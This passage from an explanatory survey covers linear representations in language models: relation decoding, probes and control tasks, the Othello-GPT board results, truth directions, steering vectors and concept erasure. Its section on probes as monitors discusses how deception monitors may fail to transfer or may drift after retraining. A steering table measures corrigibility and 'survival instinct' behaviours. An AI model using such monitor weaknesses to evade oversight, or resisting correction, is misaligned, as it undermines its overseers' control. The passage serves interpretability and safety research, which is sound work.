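A single vector can't contain every country's capital. If we ignore rescaling and the remaining attention layers, adding it changes the score of "Beijing" by the same amount whether the text is about China or Poland. It must therefore favour capitals in general, while the activation for "China" already favours "Beijing" over "Warsaw". The starting position of about tenth, out of some 50,000 tokens, is consistent with this. The 2013 arithmetic also depended heavily on the answer's similarity to one of the premise words.

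The vectors worked only for one-to-one relations, and word-vector arithmetic has similar trouble with other relations. But the past tense had the worst results, although inflections are what word vectors represent most regularly. The method also transferred unevenly to GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, with good results for capitalising and weaker effects on the other two tasks. These results show that a transformer can use word2vec-style addition, but not that it usually does.

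A function vector, or task vector, is a vector that makes a model carry out a task. It represents an operation, such as naming a country's capital, rather than a property of one word. Hendel et al. (2023) and Todd et al. (2024) found evidence that a model given examples in its prompt applies a kind of function to each new input.

### A matrix for each relation

Many relations need more than addition. Suppose that the activation for "Miles Davis" contains both Davis's instrument and his birthplace. To complete "Miles Davis plays the", the model has to keep the instrument and ignore the birthplace. Adding a fixed vector can't do this, because the activations for two trumpeters from different towns would be just as far apart after the addition as before. Multiplying by a matrix can, because the matrix can set the birthplace part to zero.

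Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether a matrix is enough. They revived the linear relational embeddings of Paccanaro and Hinton, but extracted the matrices from a finished model instead of training them. For each relation, they:

1. recorded the activation $s$ at the subject, such as "Miles Davis", in an earlier layer, and the last activation $o$, from which the model predicts "trumpet";
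2. calculated how much each number in $o$ changes when each number in $s$ changes slightly, which gives a matrix called the Jacobian;
3. averaged the Jacobians of eight examples to get $W$, and calculated an average constant term $b$;
4. predicted the last activation for new subjects as $\beta Ws+b$.

They needed the constant $\beta$ because $W$ by itself underestimated the changes. They called the result faithful if its top token matched the model's own.

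Their dataset covered 47 relations, including facts, common sense, grammar and social biases, and they used only questions that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the formula matched GPT-J on most subjects. A fixed offset did worse for every type of relation. The formula failed badly on some relations, most notably the one between companies and their chief executives. No linear method matched GPT-J more than 6% of the time on that relation, although GPT-J answered 69 of the questions correctly.

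Hernandez and colleagues also used the formula to change the model's answers. They inverted it to find how to alter the activation for "Miles Davis" so that the model would predict "guitar". When they chose the settings that made these edits work best, the edits succeeded more often in relations where the formula was more faithful (a correlation of 0.84). This is evidence that the model uses the information the formula extracts.

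The formula could even recover facts that the model failed to state. When a prompt repeated the falsehood that England's capital is Oslo, GPT-J almost never answered "London". The formula's top three answers included the correct one for 71% of 11,891 such prompts.

These experiments also suggest a reason for the gap between the middle and last layers. For the sports that athletes play, the formula worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then abruptly stopped working. When the researchers removed the words "plays the sport of", so that the sport came straight after the athlete's name, the formula kept working in later layers. They suggested that late layers discard facts about the current word to make room for predicting the next one.

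However, a faithful formula doesn't always reflect detailed knowledge, because it only has to match the first token of an answer. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that for 54 of 91 people, the model's answer about where they studied began with "University". A formula can match that token without distinguishing one university from another.

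Rohweder and colleagues also examined why relations differ so much. In OLMo-3-7B, a model with public training data, the formula matched the model on 87.5% of capitals but only 7.5% of people's fathers. They built a similar readout from prompts that mention no particular relation, such as "Russia is known for", and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answers to the dataset's questions. Across 28 relations, this ranking correlated at 0.74 with the formula's faithfulness. Linearity therefore seems to depend largely on how prominent a fact already is in the subject's activation, rather than on the type of relation. The main exceptions were relations with very few possible answers, such as the gender of a name, and relations with hundreds, such as parents.

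### How often a fact appears in the training text

Ethayarajh and colleagues linked word-vector analogies to how often the two words of a pair occur together. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) cited this link in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* and hypothesised that transformers would also represent frequent facts more linearly. They counted how often subjects and objects appeared together in the training data of three models and measured how often edits like the "guitar" one succeeded.

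In the two OLMo models tested, the correlation between frequency and successful edits was 0.82. Edits succeeded over 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. In versions of OLMo saved during training, the threshold stayed the same however early the model reached it.

Frequent facts are also easier for a model to learn, so it is hard to tell whether frequency affects linearity or just accuracy. Stars and their constellations are an exception, because OLMo-7B answered 84% of these questions correctly even though the average pair had appeared together just 21 times. Edits worked only 44% of the time, so the model evidently recalls these facts in some other way.

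The comparison with word vectors is limited because a gender direction draws on many words besides pairs such as "king" and "queen", while a fact about a particular star has less indirect support from other words. Direct mentions may therefore matter more for such facts. The study also found only a correlation. To show that co-occurrence causes linearity, someone would have to change the training text and retrain the model.

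In a more demanding test, Merullo and colleagues used OLMo to fit a statistical model that estimates how often an answer appears in the training text from how linear its relation is. They then applied this statistical model to GPT-J. Its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count 65% of the time, compared with 42% when they used only GPT-J's probabilities for the answers.

### Arguments and lucky guesses

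| Expectation | Grounds for it before testing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Regular word pairs have similar offsets in the unembedding | Same dot product and similar text statistics as in word2vec | Holds roughly for many relations |
| Rarer facts are less linear | Similar pattern in word vectors | Holds for most factual relations tested |
| A fixed offset can answer factual questions | Analogy with word2vec | Sometimes; a matrix usually works better |
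| Concepts have directions in middle layers | Directions are convenient for later layers to read | Holds for many concepts, with exceptions |

Only the first expectation rested on a mathematical argument, and that argument did not support exactly parallel offsets. The frequency effect was a reasonable extrapolation that researchers stated as a hypothesis and then tested. The fixed offset was a guess that mostly failed when researchers compared it with a matrix.

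The last expectation matters most in practice, because researchers usually probe and steer middle layers. Word-vector theory didn't justify it, so it was a guess, though it turned out to be right surprisingly often. The convenience argument made it plausible but gave no way to predict which concepts would have directions or in which layers.

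## Reading concepts with linear probes

With so little guidance from theory, researchers have to search for concept directions, and most of them do so with linear probes.

### Training and scoring a probe

Researchers train a probe in the same way as the classifier behind a concept activation vector, by fitting it to the activations that a finished network computes for labelled inputs. The network itself doesn't change. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many points at once. For the activation $h_k$ at layer $k$, their probe computes

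$$\text{softmax}(Wh_k+b)$$

which gives a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable. This problem is convex, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one.

With only two labels, the probe needs just one direction $w$, and a sigmoid replaces the softmax. For the invented activations used earlier, a probe could use $w$ = (−1, 2) and $b$ = −1.5. "Queen", at (4, 4), scores 2.5, which the sigmoid turns into a probability of 0.92 that the word is female. "King", at (5, 2), scores −2.5, which gives a probability of 0.08. Researchers test the probe on examples held out of training and report its accuracy or its AUROC (the AUC described earlier). AUROC is the probability that a positive example scores higher than a negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

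Alain and Bengio trained probes at 17 points in ResNet-50, an image classifier, to predict what each picture showed. The probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell to 77% about halfway through the network and 31% near the end. No layer can add information about the picture, since everything it computes comes from the layer before. The later layers only make the information easier for a linear classifier to use. A failed linear probe therefore doesn't show that the information is missing.

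A successful probe also does not show that training put the information there. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers. Random weights can spread the inputs out in a way that helps a linear classifier, so researchers often probe an untrained copy of the network for comparison.

### Control tasks

A probe is a trained model and can learn the task on its own. Suppose an activation only identifies the current word. A probe could memorise that "dog" is a noun and "eat" is a verb, and it would score well even if the network did not distinguish nouns from verbs.

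Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. Their real task was to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned one of the same labels to each word in the vocabulary and kept it fixed in every sentence, so "dog" might always count as a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising each word's label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

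They applied this to activations from ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. The figures are percentages.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe got 97.2% of the real labels right but also 71.2% of the meaningless ones, so its selectivity is 26.0 points. The large nonlinear probe did 0.1 points better on the real task, but it could also learn almost any labels, so its high score is weak evidence about ELMo.

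Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second-layer probes were more selective, with a selectivity of 31.4. Hewitt and Liang thought the first layer might make it easier to identify the word, which helps a probe memorise.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepted the need for a baseline but criticised the control task. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but the control task gives it the same label everywhere. The best possible model for the control task just memorises each word's label, so the task doesn't much resemble the linguistic one.

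Control tasks also don't show whether the network uses the information that the probe reads. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties they don't need for their main task. To test whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removed a property from the activations and measured the effect on the model's main task. Researchers can also change the property's value and check whether the output changes to match. They did this with a model that plays Othello, and the experiment became the best-known test of the linear representation hypothesis.

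### A board that linear probes could not read

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT, with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as E3 and D3, with no information about the rules or the board.

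The trained model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any of the games that open with C4, about a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on games it had never seen was 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes got at least 20% of the squares wrong at every layer, compared with 27% to 29% on an untrained network. Probes with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer. On the untrained network, these nonlinear probes still got about a quarter of the squares wrong, so they weren't just computing the board from the moves on their own.

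The model also used this information to predict moves. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the nonlinear probe's output was a board with one disc changed. They then counted the legal moves on the new board that the model failed to predict and the illegal moves it predicted. Over 1,000 cases, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.23 errors to 0.22. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can reach. Adjustments based on the linear probes produced more errors than leaving the activations unchanged.

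Li and colleagues concluded that the board representation seemed "nonlinear in an essential way". If so, the strong form of the hypothesis was false.

### What Nanda wrote before the test

Nanda wrote in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* (March 2023) that a truly nonlinear representation of the board would have made him notably more pessimistic about reverse-engineering neural networks. He had thought it more likely that the model represented some simpler features linearly and that the nonlinear probe computed the colours from them, but he regarded the successful interventions as moderate evidence against this.

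He examined single neurons and found a clue to what the simpler features were, which the hypothesis didn't specify. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when the colours were reversed. He then wrote in his notes, "Maybe linear probes suck because it's turn based", and added that the model might not represent black and white as such.

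He immediately tested this by training separate linear probes for odd and even moves, and they were almost perfectly accurate. Olah later helped him see a simpler description, in which the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent.

Nanda also learned that Olah had discussed the question separately with Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2022 paper. Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe was doing computation on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg had expected the representation to be nonlinear.

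Nanda's note meets the standard for an advance prediction because he wrote it before he trained the probes, and if they had failed, his idea would have been wrong. But he published it only with the result, and his account of Olah's prediction is second-hand. The predictions also tested different things. Olah's followed from the general hypothesis, but a failed probe couldn't have refuted it because it didn't name a feature. Nanda predicted a specific feature, though he got the idea from the network itself.

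### From black and white to mine and yours

A small example shows why linear probes failed on colour. Suppose the model stores two numbers for an occupied square, ownership and turn. Ownership is 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Turn is 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is.

| Disc | Player to move | Ownership | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
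| Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| White | Black | −1 | 1 |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| White | White | 1 | −1 |

Black discs are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and white discs are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates the two colours, and the average position of each colour is (0, 0). The product of the two coordinates is 1 for black and −1 for white, and a probe with a hidden layer can compute it. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probes had learned to compute something like this product.

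It would also explain why the linear probes got about three quarters of the squares right. Roughly half of the squares are empty over a whole game, so a probe that classifies every empty square correctly and picks a colour at random for the rest will score about 75%.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) repeated the test more carefully. They trained a probe for each layer on up to 3.5 million games and tested it on 1,000 others. A baseline that chose each square's most common state at that point in the game was 61.8% accurate.

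| Probe | Accuracy at worst layer | Accuracy at best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 62.2% | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 88.6% | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 90.9% | 99.6% |

With the new labels, the linear probe outperformed the nonlinear one. To test whether the model used the new directions, Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction for one square to the activations. A probe's direction is not always the right vector to add, but here it worked. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the earlier gradient method under the same scoring. Adding the "empty" direction made the model treat a disc as if nobody had played it.

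They also found an unexpected direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.69 to 0.49. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also changed the model's moves by altering a linear board representation, and concluded that the model develops and uses this representation about halfway through its layers.

The board directions don't explain everything the model does. From about move 30 onwards, it often found the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes could read the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves near the end of a game, so a simpler rule may be enough. Changing the board directions still worked in these late positions, averaging 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the change, so the model may combine several methods. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* later found evidence that the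 model computes the board with many separate rules, each covering a small area. This is compatible with the linear result, which concerns only how the model stores the board.

### Changing the feature after a failure

The Othello result also shows how a defender of the hypothesis can blame any failure on the choice of feature. The first linear probes failed, but after Nanda described the feature differently, the failure no longer counted against the hypothesis. In the extreme case, a researcher could choose any direction, call whatever it measures a feature, and declare the feature linear.

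Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that what counts as a natural feature "may be in the eye of the beholder", and gave an example about gravity. Suppose a neuron in a model of the physical world has a value equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents distance nonlinearly but squared distance linearly, and Newton's law of gravitation uses squared distance.

The best answer is that the new definition passed a separate test. If the model represents ownership as a direction, adding that direction should make it play as if the disc had changed sides. The same test failed with the black and white directions, so success was not guaranteed. Independent support came from the model's attention layers, where some units attended only to the current player's moves or only to the opponent's. The rules of Othello are also the same for both players, so a model that tracks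 ownership needs to learn them only once.

However, interventions with the nonlinear probe had also succeeded. Success alone therefore doesn't show whether the model stores ownership linearly or colour nonlinearly, since each can be worked out from the other given whose turn it is. The linear description is preferable mainly because it is simpler and one addition is enough to make the change.

Nanda and colleagues credited Mikolov, Yih and Zweig's 2013 paper with introducing the linear representation hypothesis and said that their own results showed its "real predictive power". This is fair for Othello-GPT, but it doesn't answer the objection for the hypothesis in general. If ownership had also failed, supporters of the hypothesis could have tried another feature.

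### Places, dates and truth

Othello has a correct board for every list of moves, so the labels are certain. Concepts in ordinary text are harder to label, though numerical properties are some of the clearest cases. According to Lee and colleagues, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) found linear representations of the latitude and longitude of places and the release dates of books in Llama 2 and Pythia, a family of open models. Each probe is a regression, so the latitude probe should give a number close to 48.9 for "Paris". The probes' performance levelled off about halfway through the layers.

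This is harder than separating two classes, because the places have to lie in roughly the right order along a line. But the result doesn't show whether the model uses latitude to answer questions about geography.

Truth has attracted more attention, partly because a reliable truth probe might help catch false statements by language models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that, in many layers, a single boundary can separate true statements from false ones even when they concern different subjects, with "2 + 2 = 4" on one side and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other. Other researchers have made models' answers more truthful by changing activations along directions associated with truth.

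The directions don't transfer perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues cite Marks and Tegmark (2024) for the finding that the truth direction can shift when statements contain a negation, and Orgad and colleagues (2025) for evidence that truth probes may pick up peculiarities of their training dataset. A model's answer also sometimes differs from a probe's prediction based on the model's activations.

Negation can cause the same problem as the two colours in Othello. A probe trained on sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" could get all of them right by detecting whether the two names belong together. It would then wrongly classify "Paris is not in France" as true and "Paris is not in Japan" as false. Truth depends on both whether the names belong together and whether the sentence is negated, but none of the training sentences are negated. Real probes may fail for other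 reasons, but this hypothetical example shows why a high score on one dataset is weak evidence that a probe measures truth.

### How a truth direction could form

Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that a model that only predicts text would separate true statements from false ones because false statements tend to appear together. After a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, a text is more likely to include a claim that the Earth is flat, so a model that recognises the first falsehood can better predict the second.

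They looked for this pattern in news articles in which annotators had judged whether each event happened. The annotators labeled about 2.1% of the event mentions "certainly false". If these labels were scattered at random, two mentions in the same article would both have the label 0.044% of the time, but the observed figure was 0.09%. This evidence is indirect, because an article can truthfully report that something didn't happen.

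They then trained small transformers on artificial data. Each example contained two questions with their answers, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both answers were correct, and otherwise both were random. A model that can tell from the first answer which kind of example it is reading can reduce its average error on the second by up to

$$-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

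bits. This is 1 bit if half of the examples are true and 0.08 bits if 99% are.

The simplest version, a one-layer model, learns to compare the answer in the text with the one it has memorised. After "capital of France" and "Rome", it adds a vector for "Paris" and subtracts one for "Rome". If the text had contained "Paris" instead, the two vectors would have cancelled out, so a false statement leaves a longer vector than a true one.

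The next step in the model divides the whole vector by its length, which turns this difference into a direction. Suppose the part of the vector that doesn't depend on truth has length 3, and a false answer adds a mismatch of length 2 at right angles to it. The total length is 3 for a true statement and √13, or about 3.6, for a false one. After the division, the unchanging part has length 1 for the true statement and 0.83 for the false one, so a linear probe can separate them with a threshold between the two. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that without the division, no linear probe could separate true from false at the position of the first answer.

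The model memorised the facts within a few training steps, then took much longer to separate true from false. In the simplest model, the direction appeared even when all the training examples were true, so it doesn't always require falsehoods that cluster together. But when the researchers also trained the model's attention on purely true examples, the model stopped attending to the first answer and couldn't handle false statements.

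This account explains linear truth probes after the fact, but it also implies that a false statement early in a text should affect a language model's later predictions. The team reported this effect in pretrained models. However, "truth" in the artificial data just means the most frequent answer, so if the same mechanism operates in language models, a truth probe might classify a common misconception as true.

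### A perfect score from the wrong cue

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, tested an even broader distinction, between prompts that require reasoning and prompts that require recalling a fact. Earlier work had reported that a single direction separates the two, and DiRL, a 2026 training method, had used such a direction as a fixed reference point throughout reinforcement learning.

In the first comparison, the reasoning problems were so much longer than the factual questions that prompt length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.994. Nabi therefore chose 200 prompts of each kind with similar lengths and recorded activations from all 28 layers of a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. On these prompts, a single direction, the difference between the two groups' average activations, scored as well as a probe on all 1,024 dimensions.

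| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single direction, best layer | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Full linear probe, best layer | 99.75% | 1.00 |
| Linear probe trained on random labels | 48.75% | 0.48 |
| Prompt length only | 64.75% | 0.66 |
| Words in the prompt only | 96.00% | 0.99 |

The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the property being probed. Nabi's probe has a selectivity of 51 points with random labels as the control. But the last row comes from a classifier that didn't use the model's activations. Vocabulary is enough to distinguish a maths problem from a trivia question, so the direction may represent little more than this difference in vocabulary. A random-label control can show that a probe isn't just memorising, but not which of several related properties it has found.

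Nabi then compared the model with a version trained further with reinforcement learning on maths problems. The two groups of prompts were still perfectly separable, but the direction that separated them had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.453, an angle of about 63 degrees. The two directions are far closer than random ones would be, but the change is evidence against the assumption that the original direction stays valid throughout training.

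Researchers can make controls stricter by designing them to test a particular alternative explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026) trained probes on activations from models' written-out reasoning to predict whether patching an activation (copying it into another run) would succeed. Patching succeeds more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The study therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, much as Fournier and colleagues had shuffled countries and capitals. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than the control probes did on the shuffled ones. The average advantage in AUROC was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

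### Probes as monitors

Some safety researchers want to use probes to monitor a model's activations while it runs and flag signs of deception or other dangerous behaviour. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes" and described them as simple, boring and effective. He thinks developers should combine them with other methods.

Linear probes need little computation. A probe on Llama 2 7B takes about 4,000 multiplications per token, whereas the model itself takes several billion. A probe used as a monitor depends less on the linear representation hypothesis than other uses of directions do. It only has to give correct warnings, and it can do so even if the model doesn't use the direction or the concept has several directions.

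Transfer matters more for a monitor than for an experiment, however, because developers have to train the monitor on examples of deception they can collect or invent, then rely on it in situations that may look quite different. The failures of truth probes and the vocabulary cue in Nabi's data suggest that a monitor could fail in those situations. Nabi's other result suggests that developers should also retest a monitor, and perhaps retrain it, whenever they train the underlying model further.

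### Predictions and outcomes

Othello-GPT is the clearest success for the hypothesis in this research. Li and colleagues had published good evidence that the model represented the board nonlinearly, but Olah and Nanda correctly expected a linear representation. The hypothesis gave Nanda a reason to keep looking after the first probes failed, although he had to study the model's neurons to learn what to look for.

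The expectation that a direction would stay fixed during reinforcement learning was also specific enough to be falsified, and it failed in Nabi's test. Evidence for a universal truth direction is mixed, since probes work across many subjects but not reliably across negation or different datasets. The results for latitude and dates fit the hypothesis, but a failed probe would have been little evidence against its weak form.

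## Changing behaviour by adding a direction

Probes only read activations. To change what a language model writes, researchers use steering vectors, which they usually get by subtraction, as in word-vector arithmetic. They run the model on two contrasting prompts, subtract one set of activations from the other, and add the difference to the model's activations while it processes a new prompt.

### A vector from two prompts

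Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, called this activation addition and cited word2vec's analogies as an earlier form of the same arithmetic. If $h_+$ and $h_-$ are the activations for the two prompts at some layer, the activation $h$ for the new text becomes

$$h'=h+c\,(h_+-h_-)$$

where $c$ sets the strength. The method needs no training. When they subtracted "Hate" from "Love" and added the result to the prompt "I hate you because", the model continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". For demonstrations like this they picked the most compelling of three outputs, so their measurements are better evidence.

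In one experiment, researchers added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. At layer 6, where the effect peaked, over 90% of the texts generated with the vector contained a wedding-related word, compared with about 2% of those generated without it. The effect declined at later layers. The vector hardly changed the model's answers to factual questions.

In another experiment, the model had to continue film reviews with the opposite sentiment. Steering raised Llama 3's success rate from 42% to 67% on negative reviews and from 14% to 27% on positive ones, but it also made the text less fluent. Steering had a much smaller effect on toxic language, lowering Llama 3's average toxicity score from 0.114 to 0.108.

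### Averaging over many pairs

Like word pairs, two prompts usually differ in more ways than the intended one. Suppose the first number in an activation measures positive sentiment and the second measures formality. If "Love" is (3, 1) and "Hate" is (−1, 2), their difference is (4, −1). Adding it to an activation of (−2, 5) gives (2, 4), which makes the sentiment positive but also lowers the formality. If another pair of prompts has a difference of (4, 1), the average of the two differences is (4, 0). Adding this average to the original activation gives (2, 5), so only the sentiment changes. Adding it at a strength of 0.5 gives (0, 5), which makes the sentiment neutral.

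Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over hundreds of pairs:

$$v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(a_i^+-a_i^-\big)$$

Each pair of prompts used one multiple-choice question, ending once with the letter of the answer that showed the target behaviour (positive) and once with the letter of the other answer (negative). The researchers took the activations at that letter and averaged the differences between positive and negative across all pairs. This is called a difference in means, because subtracting the average negative activation from the average positive one gives the same vector. They later added the vector at every position after the user's prompt.

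"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tested seven behaviours in the chat versions of Llama 2. For five of them, the table gives the average probability that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
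| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of these effects are large, but adding the sycophancy vector slightly reduced sycophantic answers. The results may somewhat overstate the effects, because Panickssery and colleagues chose the layer by trying every layer on the held-out test questions. The best layer was 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one.

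Combining the vector with an instruction often worked better than either alone. For corrigibility, an instruction raised the probability to 0.79, and adding the vector as well raised it to 0.93.

Panickssery and colleagues reported that steering did little damage to general knowledge. On two-option questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the unsteered model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. Subtracting the hallucination vector lowered this to 0.57. Guessing would give 0.5, so the model lost almost half its advantage over chance. Most of the other vectors had smaller effects. Large steering strengths also made open-ended answers worse, so the researchers limited the range they used.

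Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, applying the difference in means to personality traits. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that an automated procedure can produce the contrasting examples from just a plain-language description of the trait. Developers can then use the vector to monitor the trait, or subtract the vector to suppress a trait, such as one that fine-tuning introduced by accident. Later work combined ten such vectors, one for each end of the five standard personality dimensions. According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Arditi and colleagues reported evidence for a single direction behind refusal.

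### Removing a concept

Researchers can also remove a direction from activations, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with gender in word vectors. With the invented vectors for "man", "king", "woman" and "queen", subtracting the average male vector from the average female one gives (−1, 2). Projecting out this direction moves "man" and "woman" both to (2.8, 1.4), and "king" and "queen" both to (4.8, 2.4). The new vectors still encode royalty but not gender.

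*LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, shows that erasure succeeds, meaning no linear classifier can do better than always giving the same answer, if and only if every class has the same average activation. This is because a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. Classes with the same average activation therefore have the same average score, and variation in individual scores around that average can't reduce the expected value of any convex loss function. Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection would not necessarily equalise the averages of all male- and female-leaning words.

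Many edits can equalise the averages, and LEACE finds the one that changes the activations least, as measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(x)=x-W^{+}PW\big(x-\mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

Here $W$ whitens the activations, $P$ picks out the part of the whitened space that varies with the concept, and $W^{+}$ reverses the whitening. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that ordinary projection is the special case where the activations already have zero mean and equal, uncorrelated variation in every direction.

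The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. In the simplified Othello example, black and white discs have the same average activation, so LEACE would change nothing, although a nonlinear probe could still recover the colours. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) adds that the guarantee applies to the data as a whole, not within each group. After gender is erased from a set of biographies, for instance, a linear classifier might still detect it among the nurses alone.

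The LEACE team erased gender from BERT's activations for a set of biographies. BERT is an early transformer. A linear classifier could then identify gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained that classifier on the edited activations, the gap rose to 0.158.

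### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can raise the average score even when it fails on many inputs. For example, if it raises the scores of six inputs by 2 points each and lowers the scores of four by 1 point each, the average rises by 0.8. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) therefore measured the effect on individual inputs, using 40 datasets and two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each input, they varied the steering strength from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how steeply the model's preference for the target answer rose with strength. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs.

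Some of the variation came from the question format. Some vectors worked better when the target answer was "A", others when it was "B", even though the training pairs contained both equally often. Tan and colleagues also found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a correlation of 0.77. Vectors often worked when the prompt changed, but they transferred better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because developers often want to steer a model towards behaviour it doesn't normally show.

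Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined whether the training pairs could explain why steering is unreliable. In tests on Llama 2 7B with 36 datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all inputs, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences for individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the positive and negative activations were well separated along the steering vector.

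The individual differences agreed only weakly, even in the best cases. In the most steerable datasets, they were typically about twice as long as their average, because much of each difference cancelled out in the average. In the least steerable datasets, they were over four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have about the same length, the average cosine between two differences is roughly 0.25 in the best datasets and below about 0.06 in the worst. Fournier and colleagues had found 0.295 for inflections and 0.031 for dictionary relations in word2vec. By this rough comparison, the steering differences were no more regular than the word offsets.

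But greater agreement doesn't necessarily make steering more reliable. Braun compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. Adding the same instruction to every positive prompt made the differences agree much more closely, probably in part because they all included the effect of that instruction. Yet no type of prompt clearly worked best. A shorter paper on the same research, *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), concluded that steering is unreliable when a behaviour has no coherent direction.

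*Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations instead of adding a vector to them, which may help if one fixed offset is too simple for some behaviours. A rotation leaves an activation's length unchanged, and how far it moves the activation depends on where the activation starts.

### Steering compared with prompting

Asking a model for what you want is often easier than adding a direction. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared steering with prompting for 500 concepts in two of Google's Gemma 2 models. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The final score was the harmonic mean of these, so it was zero if any of them was zero. *AxBench* also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concept in text.

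| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.741 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

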